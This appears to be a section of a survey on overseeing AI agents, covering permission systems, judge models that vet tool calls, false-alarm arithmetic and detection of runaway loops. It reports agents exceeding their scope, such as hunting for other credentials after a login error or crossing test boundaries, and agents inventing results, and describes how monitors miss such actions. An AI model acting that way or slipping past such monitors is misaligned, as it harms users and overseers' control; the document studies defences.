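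Nobody will write such rules by hand for every ticket, so some systems have a model derive permissions from the request. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested three of these, along with two systems in which a model judges each call separately. The 97 tasks imitate banking, travel booking, Slack messaging and general office work. In one, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the notice implies a new amount of 1,200. The researchers offered each system the correct call and three versions with a wrong amount:

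| System | How it decides | Correct amount | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model lists the tools and arguments the task may use, and updates the list during the run | Allowed | Allowed |
| AC4A, using Claude Sonnet 5 | A model writes permissions once, from the request | Allowed | Allowed |
| AC4A, using Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same | Refused | Refused |
| CaMeL | A model plans the task as a program, and the system tracks where each value came from | Refused | Refused |
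| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | Allowed | Refused |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model judges each call | Allowed | Refused two; the third never reached it |

The new amount is in the notice but not in the request, so a permission written from the request alone can't specify it. The two judging systems didn't have the notice either. They probably refused the wrong amounts, which included 0 and 0.01, because they were implausible as rent. A wrong but plausible amount, such as 1,300, might have passed.

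Across all tasks, Sharma and colleagues measured the share of unneeded calls that each system would allow, weighted by harm. Two systems differed by less than 0.009 on this measure, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks under the stricter one. Tight permissions therefore don't have to block useful work. However, the measure gives an irreversible payment 27 times the weight of reading the wrong file, so scores depend more on blocking payments than on protecting files such as passport scans.

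### A second model as judge

ScopeJudge (Caldwell and colleagues, July 2026) tests judges, which are separate models that receive an agent's proposed tool call and decide whether the agent may make it. The paper uses 100 runs in which agents built on five different models attempted the ScopeBench tasks. Five professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their systems, labelled each of the 4,897 tool calls as in or out of scope. They could read the request and everything that had happened up to that call. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls were out of scope.

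Raw agreement between the testers would be misleading because violations are rare. Two people who each marked 7.7% of calls at random would agree on about 86% of them, mostly because both had left the call unmarked. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

The testers' kappa was 0.64, which means their agreement was 64% of the way from chance (0) to perfect (1). All five gave the same label to 88.1% of the calls.

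Three other measures describe the judges. Recall is the share of real violations that a judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A judge that flagged every call would have perfect recall but a precision of only 7.7%. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

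For comparison, the researchers scored each tester against the majority of the other four. The average F1 was 0.78, with individual scores from 0.63 to 0.89.

They then tested eight models as judges, each with five different amounts of context. The table shows each model's result with the amount of context that gave it the highest F1. "Everything" means the request and the whole run so far, including the agent's reasoning.

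| Judge | Context with best F1 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Everything | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.66 | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Everything | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.60 | $17.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Request, earlier calls, summarised results | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.57 | $2.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.55 | $2.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Request | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.50 | $1.15 |
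| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Everything | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.47 | $9.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Request | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.43 | $1.84 |
| Trinity Large | Request | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.42 | $0.76 |

The best judge, GLM-5.2, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. The shop could in principle run it on its own machines and judge calls without sending customers' data to another outside company.

Without the request, seven of the eight judges caught less than 5% of violations, and the median recall was 0.5%. When the judges also received the request, recall rose to between 60% and 94%. In the version without the request, the judges had standing rules to enforce "the instruction", but those rules listed no forbidden systems or data. A general policy that banned passport scans outright could still catch a read of one.

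Showing the judge more of the run than the request helped some models and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of violations with the request alone but only 43% when it also saw the earlier calls. GLM-5.2 improved with the earlier calls, but adding results and reasoning nearly doubled the cost for little gain. Caldwell and colleagues therefore recommend GLM-5.2 with only the request and earlier calls as the cheaper option. It caught 87% of violations at $3.22 per 1,000 calls, although half of the roughly 650 calls it flagged were legitimate. If a missed violation would be very serious, they recommend Claude Opus 4.8 with the request alone, which caught 94% but flagged almost a fifth of all calls.

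Each combination ran only once, so small differences between judges mean little. The testers were among the paper's authors, all of whom work at the security company Dreadnode.

### How far this applies to office work

The ScopeBench requests state what the agent must not do. Ana wrote only that her order arrived broken, so a judge has to infer that a refund doesn't require Ben's order, which is probably harder than applying a stated prohibition. But a refund agent's actions are easier to compare with a request, because it makes simple calls with an order number or an amount, while the security agents could write almost any command.

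The security tasks were also designed to tempt the agent by placing its goal beyond the boundary, so it had to break the rules or fail. Most refund tasks don't create that temptation, so violations in them are probably much rarer than 7.7%. A monitor for office work should still need to read the request, but its exact scores may differ.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the company's own figures from everyday programming. Auto mode replaces many of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a judge. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the judge blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

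Auto mode also allows file reads without consulting the judge, since reading a file changes nothing. If the NordLayer assistant had run in auto mode and opened its password file with the ordinary reading tool, the judge would not have received any of the ten reads. The assistant's later search through the environment variables is much closer to what the judge should catch. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode blocks include a similar case, in which an agent hit a login error and started looking for other credentials.

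### Judging the whole run

A judge that receives one call at a time can miss a problem that builds up over several. Looking up another customer's complaint may help the agent understand a product defect, but forty such lookups are harder to justify. In ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues used a judge that could search the complete record of a run. The judge had to name the offending call and the rule it broke. The task's designers also gave the judge a list of what was forbidden, which the agent never received.

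The designers had hidden a secret code behind each boundary, so submitting the code proved that an agent had crossed the boundary. Agents did this in 227 of the 1,440 runs with restrictions. The judge flagged another 331 runs. Searching the tool results for the code would have found only 46 of these, because in the other 285 the agent appeared to cross the boundary without obtaining the code.

Not all 331 were real violations. An expert checked 100 of the runs that hadn't submitted the code, without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged every violation the expert found, but only 36 of its 50 flags were correct. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that the judge wrongly flagged 9.5% of clean runs. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 clean refunds a month would get 950 false alarms.

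This judge works after the run, when the agent has already read the data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the agent's sequence of actions while it is still working. The company built the monitor after a model designed for very long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases with the new safeguards and reports that they caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

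### Testing whether data influenced a call

Protected data can also affect a call without appearing in it. Suppose the shop lets its agent use customers' incomes for instalment plans but not for product recommendations. The agent might still offer Ana the luxury model because she earns a lot, but the call would contain only the word "luxury". Dong and colleagues use a counterfactual test for this, changing only the protected value and checking whether the call changes.

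The researchers gave two DeepSeek models the same task with an income of $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, and prohibited them from using the income. Each model handled each income five times under each of two conditions, for a total of 60 calls. The outputs differed in 58 of the 60 matched pairs of calls with different incomes. They also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mainly because a model words its output differently each time, so the 58 differences are not strong evidence that the income influenced the models.

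The test therefore has to focus on fields chosen in advance and use repeated calls with the same income as a baseline. The product tier, the field most likely to reveal an effect, was "standard" in all 60 calls. For each relevant field, randomly shuffled income labels would produce a link as strong as the observed one with a probability of at least 0.118, which is too high to suggest that income had an effect.

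Finding no effect could simply mean that the test can't detect one. As a control, the researchers allowed the models to choose a standard, premium or luxury tier according to income, and the models did so correctly in all 30 calls. The tier then carried

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$$

bits of information about the income, the maximum for three equally common values. So the test can detect this kind of influence, but the result covers only two models, one task and a few fields. Because the method needs repeated runs with invented customers, the shop could use it before releasing an agent but not to judge a single live call.

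### False alarms in a million calls

Suppose a judge has 80% recall and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls. The share of its alarms that are true depends heavily on how common violations are:

| In a million calls | If 7.7% are violations | If 1 in 10,000 is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 77,000 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 61,600 | 80 |
| Legitimate calls | 923,000 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 9,230 | 9,999 |
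| Share of alarms that are true | 87% | 0.8% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are violations, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second a reviewer has to check about 126 alarms to find one violation. Nobody has reliably measured how common violations are in office work, so the rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration.

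A false-alarm rate of 1% is also lower than GLM-5.2 achieved in ScopeJudge, where its cheaper version wrongly flagged about 7% of legitimate calls, although many of those calls came close to a boundary. At the rates Anthropic reports for auto mode, the judge would catch 83 of the 100 rare violations and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

The shop could make a larger share of its alarms true by judging only the calls that could do serious harm. Suppose 20,000 of the million calls involve payments or passport scans, and these include 50 of the 100 violations. The judge in the table would then flag 40 of those 50 violations and raise about 200 false alarms. About one alarm in six would be true, but the shop would miss the other 50 violations because the judge would not check those calls.

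### When the judge is wrong

Text that misleads an agent may also mislead its judge. ScopeJudge didn't measure this risk, which grows when the judge reads tool results that an outsider could have written. Anthropic gives its judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the judge directly and keeps the agent from justifying its actions to the judge. Anthropic also found that adding the omitted material made the judge worse at spotting actions that went too far.

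However, this kind of judge can't check where a value came from. If the support agent looks up order 4390, the judge can detect that Ana never mentioned it, but not whether the agent got the number from her purchase history or from a search through other people's complaints.

Judges also make mistakes about what users have approved. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and auto mode missed 81% of the violations. The researchers chose unusually difficult cases, so that figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it suggests that a judge works less well when users are vague about what the agent may touch.

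A command can also do more than its name suggests. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote part of the program's source code. The paper proposes an alternative that first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the judge a short report of its effects. Here the report showed the overwritten file, so the judge blocked the command, and the agent copied the files safely by itself.

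Even experts disagree about scope, so no judge can match all of them. All five testers agreed on only 68 of the 100 complete runs, because one disputed call is enough to make a whole run disputed. The ScopeBench judge matched their verdict on 67 of those 68. Measured against the majority, the judge raised nine false alarms, but one or two testers had also flagged eight of those runs, so many of its apparent errors were borderline cases. The shop could settle some of these in advance, for example by deciding whether its agent may read other complaints about the same product.

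Careful human review may be more accurate, but people don't always review carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Many of those actions are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often people approve something they shouldn't. Still, someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading the prompts.

### Delay and cost

The judge in *Shall We Approve?* took a median of 3.2 seconds per approval, and one approval in twenty took longer than 6.4 seconds. Forty approvals in a row would add about two minutes to a run, which may be acceptable for a long programming task but not for a customer waiting in a chat. This judge cost only $0.019 per task. The cheaper version of GLM-5.2 in ScopeJudge would cost about $3,200 for a million calls. The judge that searched complete ScopeBench runs cost an average of $0.23 per run, or $2,300 for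 10,000 refunds.

Auto mode reduces the computation needed by judging in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and the second examines only the calls that the first flagged. This lowered false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the judge uses "a small number of extra tokens" per tool call.

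The shop could avoid the delay by letting the call run while the judge decides, which would be reasonable for an action that staff can reverse. But in the sample trace, the lookup of Ben's order took 85 milliseconds, so the agent would have the order about three seconds before the judge reached a verdict.

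## Why do agents get caught in loops, and can the fault be found before release?

A judge checks an agent's calls during or after a run, but developers can look for the missing limit that lets a loop continue before release, because it is often visible in the agent's code. The reason an agent starts repeating itself is harder to find in the code because it often lies in the model.

### A loop that the model controls

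Suppose the shop writes an ordinary program to check four hundred pages of refunds. It adds one to the page number after each page and stops after page 400, so anyone who reads the code can tell how many times the loop will run. An agent's loop may continue or end depending on what the model writes, what a tool returns or whether an error occurs, none of which is in the code.

The first example that Hou and colleagues give comes from the open-source project Bisheng. One of its functions sends requests to models from the company Moonshot and lets them search the web. In plain words, the code does the following:

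1. Set the "finish reason" to "none". This is a label that normally comes with each model reply and explains why the reply ended.
2. Start a loop that repeats as long as the finish reason is "none" or "tool calls".
3. Send the message history to the model.
4. Read the finish reason from the reply.
5. Go through the tools that the model asked for. For each web search, add the model's message and a tool message to the history.
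6. On reaching any other tool, stop going through the list.
7. Go back to step 2. If the finish reason is now something else, leave the loop and return the reply.

Normally, the model searches a few times and then answers, which changes the finish reason and ends the loop. If it keeps searching, the loop continues, and each round sends a longer history than the last. Step 6 ends only the pass through the list of tools, so the outer loop then calls the model again. If the unexpected tool was first on the list, the model receives exactly the same history as before.

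The change of finish reason is an exit, which the model may or may not trigger, whereas a rule such as "stop after ten model calls" would be a bound. A developer can tell them apart by asking whether the run would still end if the model gave the least helpful reply every time.

Error handling can also cause loops. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply from the model by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. This probably fixes most empty replies, but the code has no limit on the number of tries.

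### A limit in the wrong place

A limit also has to apply to the part of the program that repeats. Suppose the shop's agent may use ten model calls to draft a reply to Ana, and a second model checks each draft and sends it back until one passes. The agent stays within the limit on each draft, but the count restarts with every new one, so after $n$ rejected drafts it may have made $10n$ calls. The shop also has to limit the number of drafts. With a maximum of three, drafting could take no more than 30 calls. Hou and colleagues use the term "bound coverage" for the question of whether a limit applies to the part that repeats.

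Coverage gets harder when several steps can restart each other. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe an engine they built for running agents, in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. The earlier step needs new attempts to fix the problem, so the engine restores its budget. If each step had its own limit on restarts, two steps could keep restarting each other, each with its own limit apparently unused. (Albergotti's automatic top-ups had a similar effect on his prepaid credit.)

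The engine therefore has a single limit, $R$, on restarts in the whole run, and nothing restores it. If each step $v$ may make $m_v$ attempts between restarts, the total number of attempts is at most

$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v.$$

For example, three steps with limits of 3, 3 and 4 attempts allow at most 10 attempts per run, or 30 with two restarts. The engine counts restarts from a stored log because a counter in memory would reset to zero after a crash.

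Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a run ends, as long as each attempt ends and the run isn't waiting for a person's approval. The proof doesn't guarantee a useful result. It also doesn't apply if the program doesn't enforce its own limits, and the researchers found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it.

### How IAL-Scan searches for missing bounds

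IAL-Scan, the tool that Hou and colleagues built for their search and published in July 2026, reads an agent's code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. Extract the facts. IAL-Scan lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in the code, and any data that grows with each round, such as a message history. It also has descriptions of eight agent frameworks, because a framework can create a loop that isn't visible as one in the developer's code. For instance, a developer may register a tool in one file and leave it to the framework to call it.
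2. Build a graph. The points in the graph are the loops, calls and growing data, and the arrows show which point can lead to which. A path that returns to an earlier point is a feedback path.
3. Find the cycles. IAL-Scan looks for groups of points that can all reach one another. It keeps a group only if the agent can enter it and if it contains a costly call or growing data. It drops harmless cycles.
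4. Check the bounds. For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan works out what decides whether the cycle continues, and then whether a limit covers it. A framework's default limit counts, but an exit that depends on the model's output doesn't.
5. Filter the candidates. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiment, reads the relevant code for ambiguous cases. It can only suggest reasons to drop a candidate, for example because the code is a test.

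In the Bisheng example, IAL-Scan finds a cycle that contains a model call and a growing history. The cycle's only exit depends on the finish reason, so step 4 finds no bound.

*Agentproof* (2026) describes a simpler check on an agent's workflow. It looks for steps that a run can reach but from which no path leads to an end. If $\text{Reach}(v_0)$ is the set of steps that a run can reach from the start, and $\text{RevReach}(V_f)$ is the set from which it can reach an end, the trapped steps are

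$$\text{Reach}(v_0) \setminus \text{RevReach}(V_f).$$

This check finds workflows that have no exit. The Bisheng loop would pass because it has an exit that the model can take.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects written in Python:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates before the model filter | 340, in 264 projects |
| Reports after the filter | 74 |
| Failures confirmed by reading the code | 68, in 47 projects |

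Unbounded retries, repeated tool calls and conversations between agents together made up 69% of the confirmed failures. In all six false reports, the cycle was real but had a limit that IAL-Scan did not detect, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

The researchers also ran Codex, a general coding agent, with the same underlying model on the 264 projects with candidates. It found 50 of the 68 failures but raised 140 alerts and used about 34 times as many tokens per project. Codex had three minutes for each project and ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of them, so it might have found more without that limit.

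### How much the search may have missed

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents actually get caught in loops, since the paper doesn't report reproducing any of the failures in a running agent. A project can lack a bound for years without a runaway loop if its model always exits the loop. An agent can also get stuck because of a fault that IAL-Scan doesn't detect.

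It's also unclear what share of the missing bounds IAL-Scan found. The researchers checked 239 places that Codex or a simpler language-model search had flagged and IAL-Scan hadn't, and confirmed seven more failures. IAL-Scan had therefore found 68 of 75 known cases, or 91%. But the researchers looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not in the other 6,285, so the true share could be much lower.

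The comparison with Codex has a related problem because the list of 68 failures consists of IAL-Scan's own confirmed findings, so IAL-Scan found all of them. If Codex also found all seven extra cases, it would score 57 out of 75.

The model filter adds some uncertainty. The first four steps produced the same 340 candidates each time, but three runs of the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, it kept only 41. A company that checks its own agent could skip the filter and have a developer read the candidates in an afternoon, since the flagged projects averaged only 1.3 candidates each.

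IAL-Scan also leaves out causes that aren't visible in the code. To find those, researchers have to study what models do.

### Why a model repeats itself

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 bug reports from users of Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. Each problem arose from how the program handled a particular model reply. The reports included 33 retry loops, 19 of which began when the model gave a tool an unexpected argument. In one, Gemini CLI tried to replace text that didn't exactly match anything in the file. The edit failed, and the agent read the file again and tried another edit with the same mistake.

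The surrounding program affects whether such a mistake becomes a loop. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases with unexpected arguments became retry loops. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash, which is inconvenient but stops the spending. The researchers selected reports that had attracted discussion, so these numbers don't show how common loops are among users.

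Small models can become more likely to repeat a call after it fails. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models were to write a particular failing call before and after the history contained the call and its error message. Among four possible actions, the average probability of the failing call rose from 6% to 54%.

To find out why, Gumaan separated the effect of the call's presence in the history from the effect of the error message. If $C$ is the earlier history, $a$ is the failed call, $e$ is the error message and $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes $a$ next, then

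$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, e)}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{error}}.$$

The first term, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$, is the change when the history contains the call and a neutral acknowledgement. The second is the further change when the error message replaces that acknowledgement. Copying accounted for 83% of the total change, so the models were mostly repeating text because it was already in the history.

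This explains why some obvious remedies failed. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls didn't reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong worked better and removed 76% of the effect. However, the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the models that usually run commercial agents. Larger models from the same family copied less, so the effect may be weak or absent in the shop's agent.

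Models can also loop within a single reply. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models that write out their reasoning on competition mathematics problems. A reply counted as looping if the same stretch of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, a small one looped in 76% of replies and a larger one from the same family in 37%. Most models looped more often on harder problems.

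One of their explanations is that a model may find it easier to restate a fact than to identify the next useful step. Suppose that in the training examples, the useful step follows 70% of the time and a restatement 30%. If the model can't tell the useful step from four others, it divides the 70% among all five, which leaves 14% for each. The restatement is now the most likely choice, even though it was the less common one in training. In general, if the restatement has probability $p$ and the model confuses $n$ steps, the restatement wins whenever

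$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

A model that always picks the most likely option may restate the same fact repeatedly. Adding randomness to the choice reduces these loops, but Pipis and colleagues found that replies could still be longer than necessary, because the model was no better at recognising the useful step.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems intended to trigger loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Models they accessed through companies' online services, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on 5% to 23% of the problems. The same models almost never looped on two ordinary sets of exam questions. Newer models may do better. The researchers also inspected the internal activity of an open model and found that it began to return to the same few ideas while the wording was still changing. A check for identical text would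 therefore detect such a loop late.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made the same tool call with identical arguments at least three times in a row in 28.9% of test samples. In 55.3%, it kept restating the same plan without learning from the results. A second model repeated calls more often than plans, in 12.4% of samples compared with 3.6%, so neither measure can replace the other.

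Some agents repeat a longer sequence instead of a single call. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a sequence of three or more actions within a trial. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.69. The loops may have caused some of the failures, but a failing agent may be more likely to repeat itself.

### When the task is finished or impossible

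An agent can also keep working because it doesn't recognise that it has finished. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent created a new Excel sheet, as the user had asked, but then kept pressing the same button and adding more sheets instead of reporting that it was done. Problems with stopping affected 19.1% of 2,148 partly successful attempts across all models. That figure includes agents that stopped too early, so the share that went on too long is lower.

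Other tasks cannot be completed. Suppose Ana asks for a refund while the refund tool is unavailable. The agent could look up her order repeatedly, try other tools or tell her at once that it can't help. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 such tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked 283 of them and found that about 94% were impossible.

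The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly decided to continue in 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the weakest model did so in 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. An agent that wrongly continues may still give up later, so these rates don't measure how often agents get caught in runaway loops. Agents without explicit instructions to check first might continue more often.

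Even an agent that recognises an obstacle may not stop correctly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 64 impossible tasks to an agent built on GPT-5.5, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it abandoned only 26 for the right reason and without inventing a result. The other 28 of those 54 therefore include tasks where the agent stopped but gave a wrong reason, as well as any where it kept working.

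The researchers then used an automated search to improve the agent's prompts and stopping rules without changing the model. On the tasks used for the search, the share that met the standard rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a second experiment, with shop tasks like Ana's, the agent still stopped correctly on only 8 of 32 new impossible tasks, and its success on possible ones fell from 19 out of 32 to 9. The search had rewarded only correct stopping. When it also rewarded completed tasks, the agent kept its 19 successes and stopped correctly on 10 impossible tasks, although the increase from 8 to 10 could easily be chance.

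The shop could test its agent before release with pairs of requests, such as a refund the agent can make and the same refund with the payment service switched off. An agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score if the test included only the second kind.

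## How is a runaway or stuck run detected while it is running?

An agent that stops correctly in every test can still fail to stop on a ticket that nobody tested. Suppose Ana's refund has been running for ten minutes and the agent is still making calls. Something outside the model has to decide whether the run may continue. The simplest way is to count the agent's calls, which doesn't require knowing what the agent is trying to do.

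### Limits on steps, time, depth and money

```
before each model call:
    if steps >= 30                              -> end the run
    if minutes since start >= 10                -> end the run
    if depth of handed-over tasks > 2           -> end the run
    if money spent + likely cost of call > $1   -> end the run
```

The depth limit is for agents that hand subtasks to other agents, and all of those agents have to share the spending limit. As written, the time limit can't stop a call that never returns, because the run never reaches the next check, so a separate timer has to enforce it.

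Popular frameworks set very different limits. LangGraph ends a run with an error after 25 steps by default, according to LangChain's reference pages from July 2026. An environment variable can change this default, and *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the line of code that sets it. The value may differ between versions, so it's safer to set it explicitly. According to LangChain's guide to the error, complex workflows can reach the default even when nothing is wrong, and its example of a higher setting is 1,000.

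In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns either stops with an error or returns an answer the developer has prepared, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. The default limit was 10 turns in version 0.6.0, according to Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation. Anthropic's kit has no default limit. Another framework calculates the limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed, according to Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*.

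These numbers don't all measure the same thing. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangChain user describes a run with a limit of 50 that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching it. LangGraph probably counts rounds, and several tools can run in one round, so this run would have used at most 34 rounds, 17 for the model and up to 17 for tools. Such a limit doesn't cap payments or database reads, so the shop would need a separate limit for those.

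### What each extra turn costs

A step limit is also a poor guide to cost, because the program resends the whole history at each step, which makes later steps cost more than earlier ones. If each step adds $k$ tokens, $n$ steps send $k\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens in total. With $k = 2{,}000$, 50 steps send 2.55 million tokens and 100 steps send 10.1 million, so doubling the length of a run makes it about four times as expensive.

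Model providers may charge less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. If resent text costs a fraction $c$ of the normal price, the run costs as much as

$$k\left(n + c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)$$

tokens at full price. With a discount of 90%, 50 turns would cost as much as 345,000 tokens and 100 turns as much as 1.19 million. The bill is far smaller, but doubling the run still more than triples it.

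Because each turn uses more tokens than the last, the check should include the tokens the next call is likely to use, as the pseudocode above does. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp rightly checks its limits before each model call, since a later check would come after the money is spent. But its code compares the limit of 15,000 tokens only with the tokens already used. With $k = 2{,}000$, a run has used 12,000 tokens after three turns and passes the check. The fourth turn uses another 8,000, which brings the total to 20,000.

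Summarising the history keeps each call short, but it can make loops more common. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on tasks that need many tool calls. Loops occurred in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. The summaries saved almost no tokens overall, because the average run grew from 12.2 to 15.0 steps and still used about 24,000 tokens.

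### Repeated calls

Limits stop a loop eventually, while a check for repeated calls can stop it after a few steps. The usual method computes a fingerprint of each call, which is a short code that is always the same for the same text:

```
fingerprint = hash(tool name, arguments in a standard form)
add the fingerprint to a list of the last 6
if the list contains this fingerprint 3 times -> alarm
```

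Putting each call in a standard form before fingerprinting it keeps trivial differences from hiding a repeat. The engineering blog post *Agent Circuit Breakers* (tianpan.co) suggests sorting the arguments, trimming spaces and treating the word "true" and the value true as equal. Storing fingerprints instead of calls also keeps most customer data out of the monitor, although someone could recover a four-digit order number by fingerprinting all 10,000 possibilities.

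Now suppose the agent sets Ana's ticket to "awaiting payment" (A), sets it back to "open" (B), and continues to alternate:

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A | B | A | B | A |
| Identical calls in a row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of this call in the last six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A rule that checks for consecutive repeats would never fire, however long this went on, but one that checks for three identical calls in the last six would fire at the fifth call.

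A monitor can also look for a repeated sequence by comparing the last two calls with the two before them, then the last three with the previous three, and so on. In the example, this check fires at the fourth call. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) uses it to find repeated sequences of two to four actions in agents that operate a desktop computer, and treats clicks in nearly the same place as the same action. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector may miss longer or irregular cycles.

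An agent may return to an earlier state to try something else, so *TIDE* (2026) counts actions as a loop only when the agent immediately repeats the same cycle. If Ana's ticket goes from "open" to "awaiting payment" and back twice, only the second round trip counts as a loop, so two of the four actions are redundant.

### Comparing results as well as calls

Repeating a call can return a new result, so Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. They describe a similar rule in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, which flags a run as stuck when the same action produces the same result four times in a row.

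A single repeat is weak evidence that a run will fail. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A monitor that ended every run at its first repeat would therefore have stopped the about 40% of looping runs that went on to succeed.

Their experiments also suggest that a monitor should keep its own record of calls, since the agent's history may have lost some. When the researchers removed the latest call and its result from the history, the model repeated the call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when they were left in. The monitor should also count every call the agent proposes, including any that a gate blocks. When a filter blocked repeated calls and returned the old result, the model still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the filter.

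### When the wording changes

Suppose the agent searches for Ana's payment using six different wordings, such as "find payment for order 4471", "find the payment for order 4471", and "find order 4471 payment". Every search returns "no payment found". All six fingerprints differ, so no rule for exact repeats fires.

One remedy is to measure how similar two calls are. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in them, their Jaccard similarity is

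$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The first two searches share five of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.83. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* used this measure on agents' reasoning and counted a step as stagnant if its similarity to the previous one was above 0.75. The third search is reworded more heavily and shares only four of six distinct words with the second, so their similarity is 0.67 and the third search would not be counted as stagnant.

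A novelty measure instead asks how much of the recent activity is new:

```
after each call:
    mark the result as new if it has not appeared earlier in the run
    if at most 2 of the last 6 results are new -> alarm
```

In the example, only the first result is new, so the alarm comes at the sixth search, however the searches are worded. The monitor has to remove clock times from the results first, or "no payment found at 10:43" would count as new.

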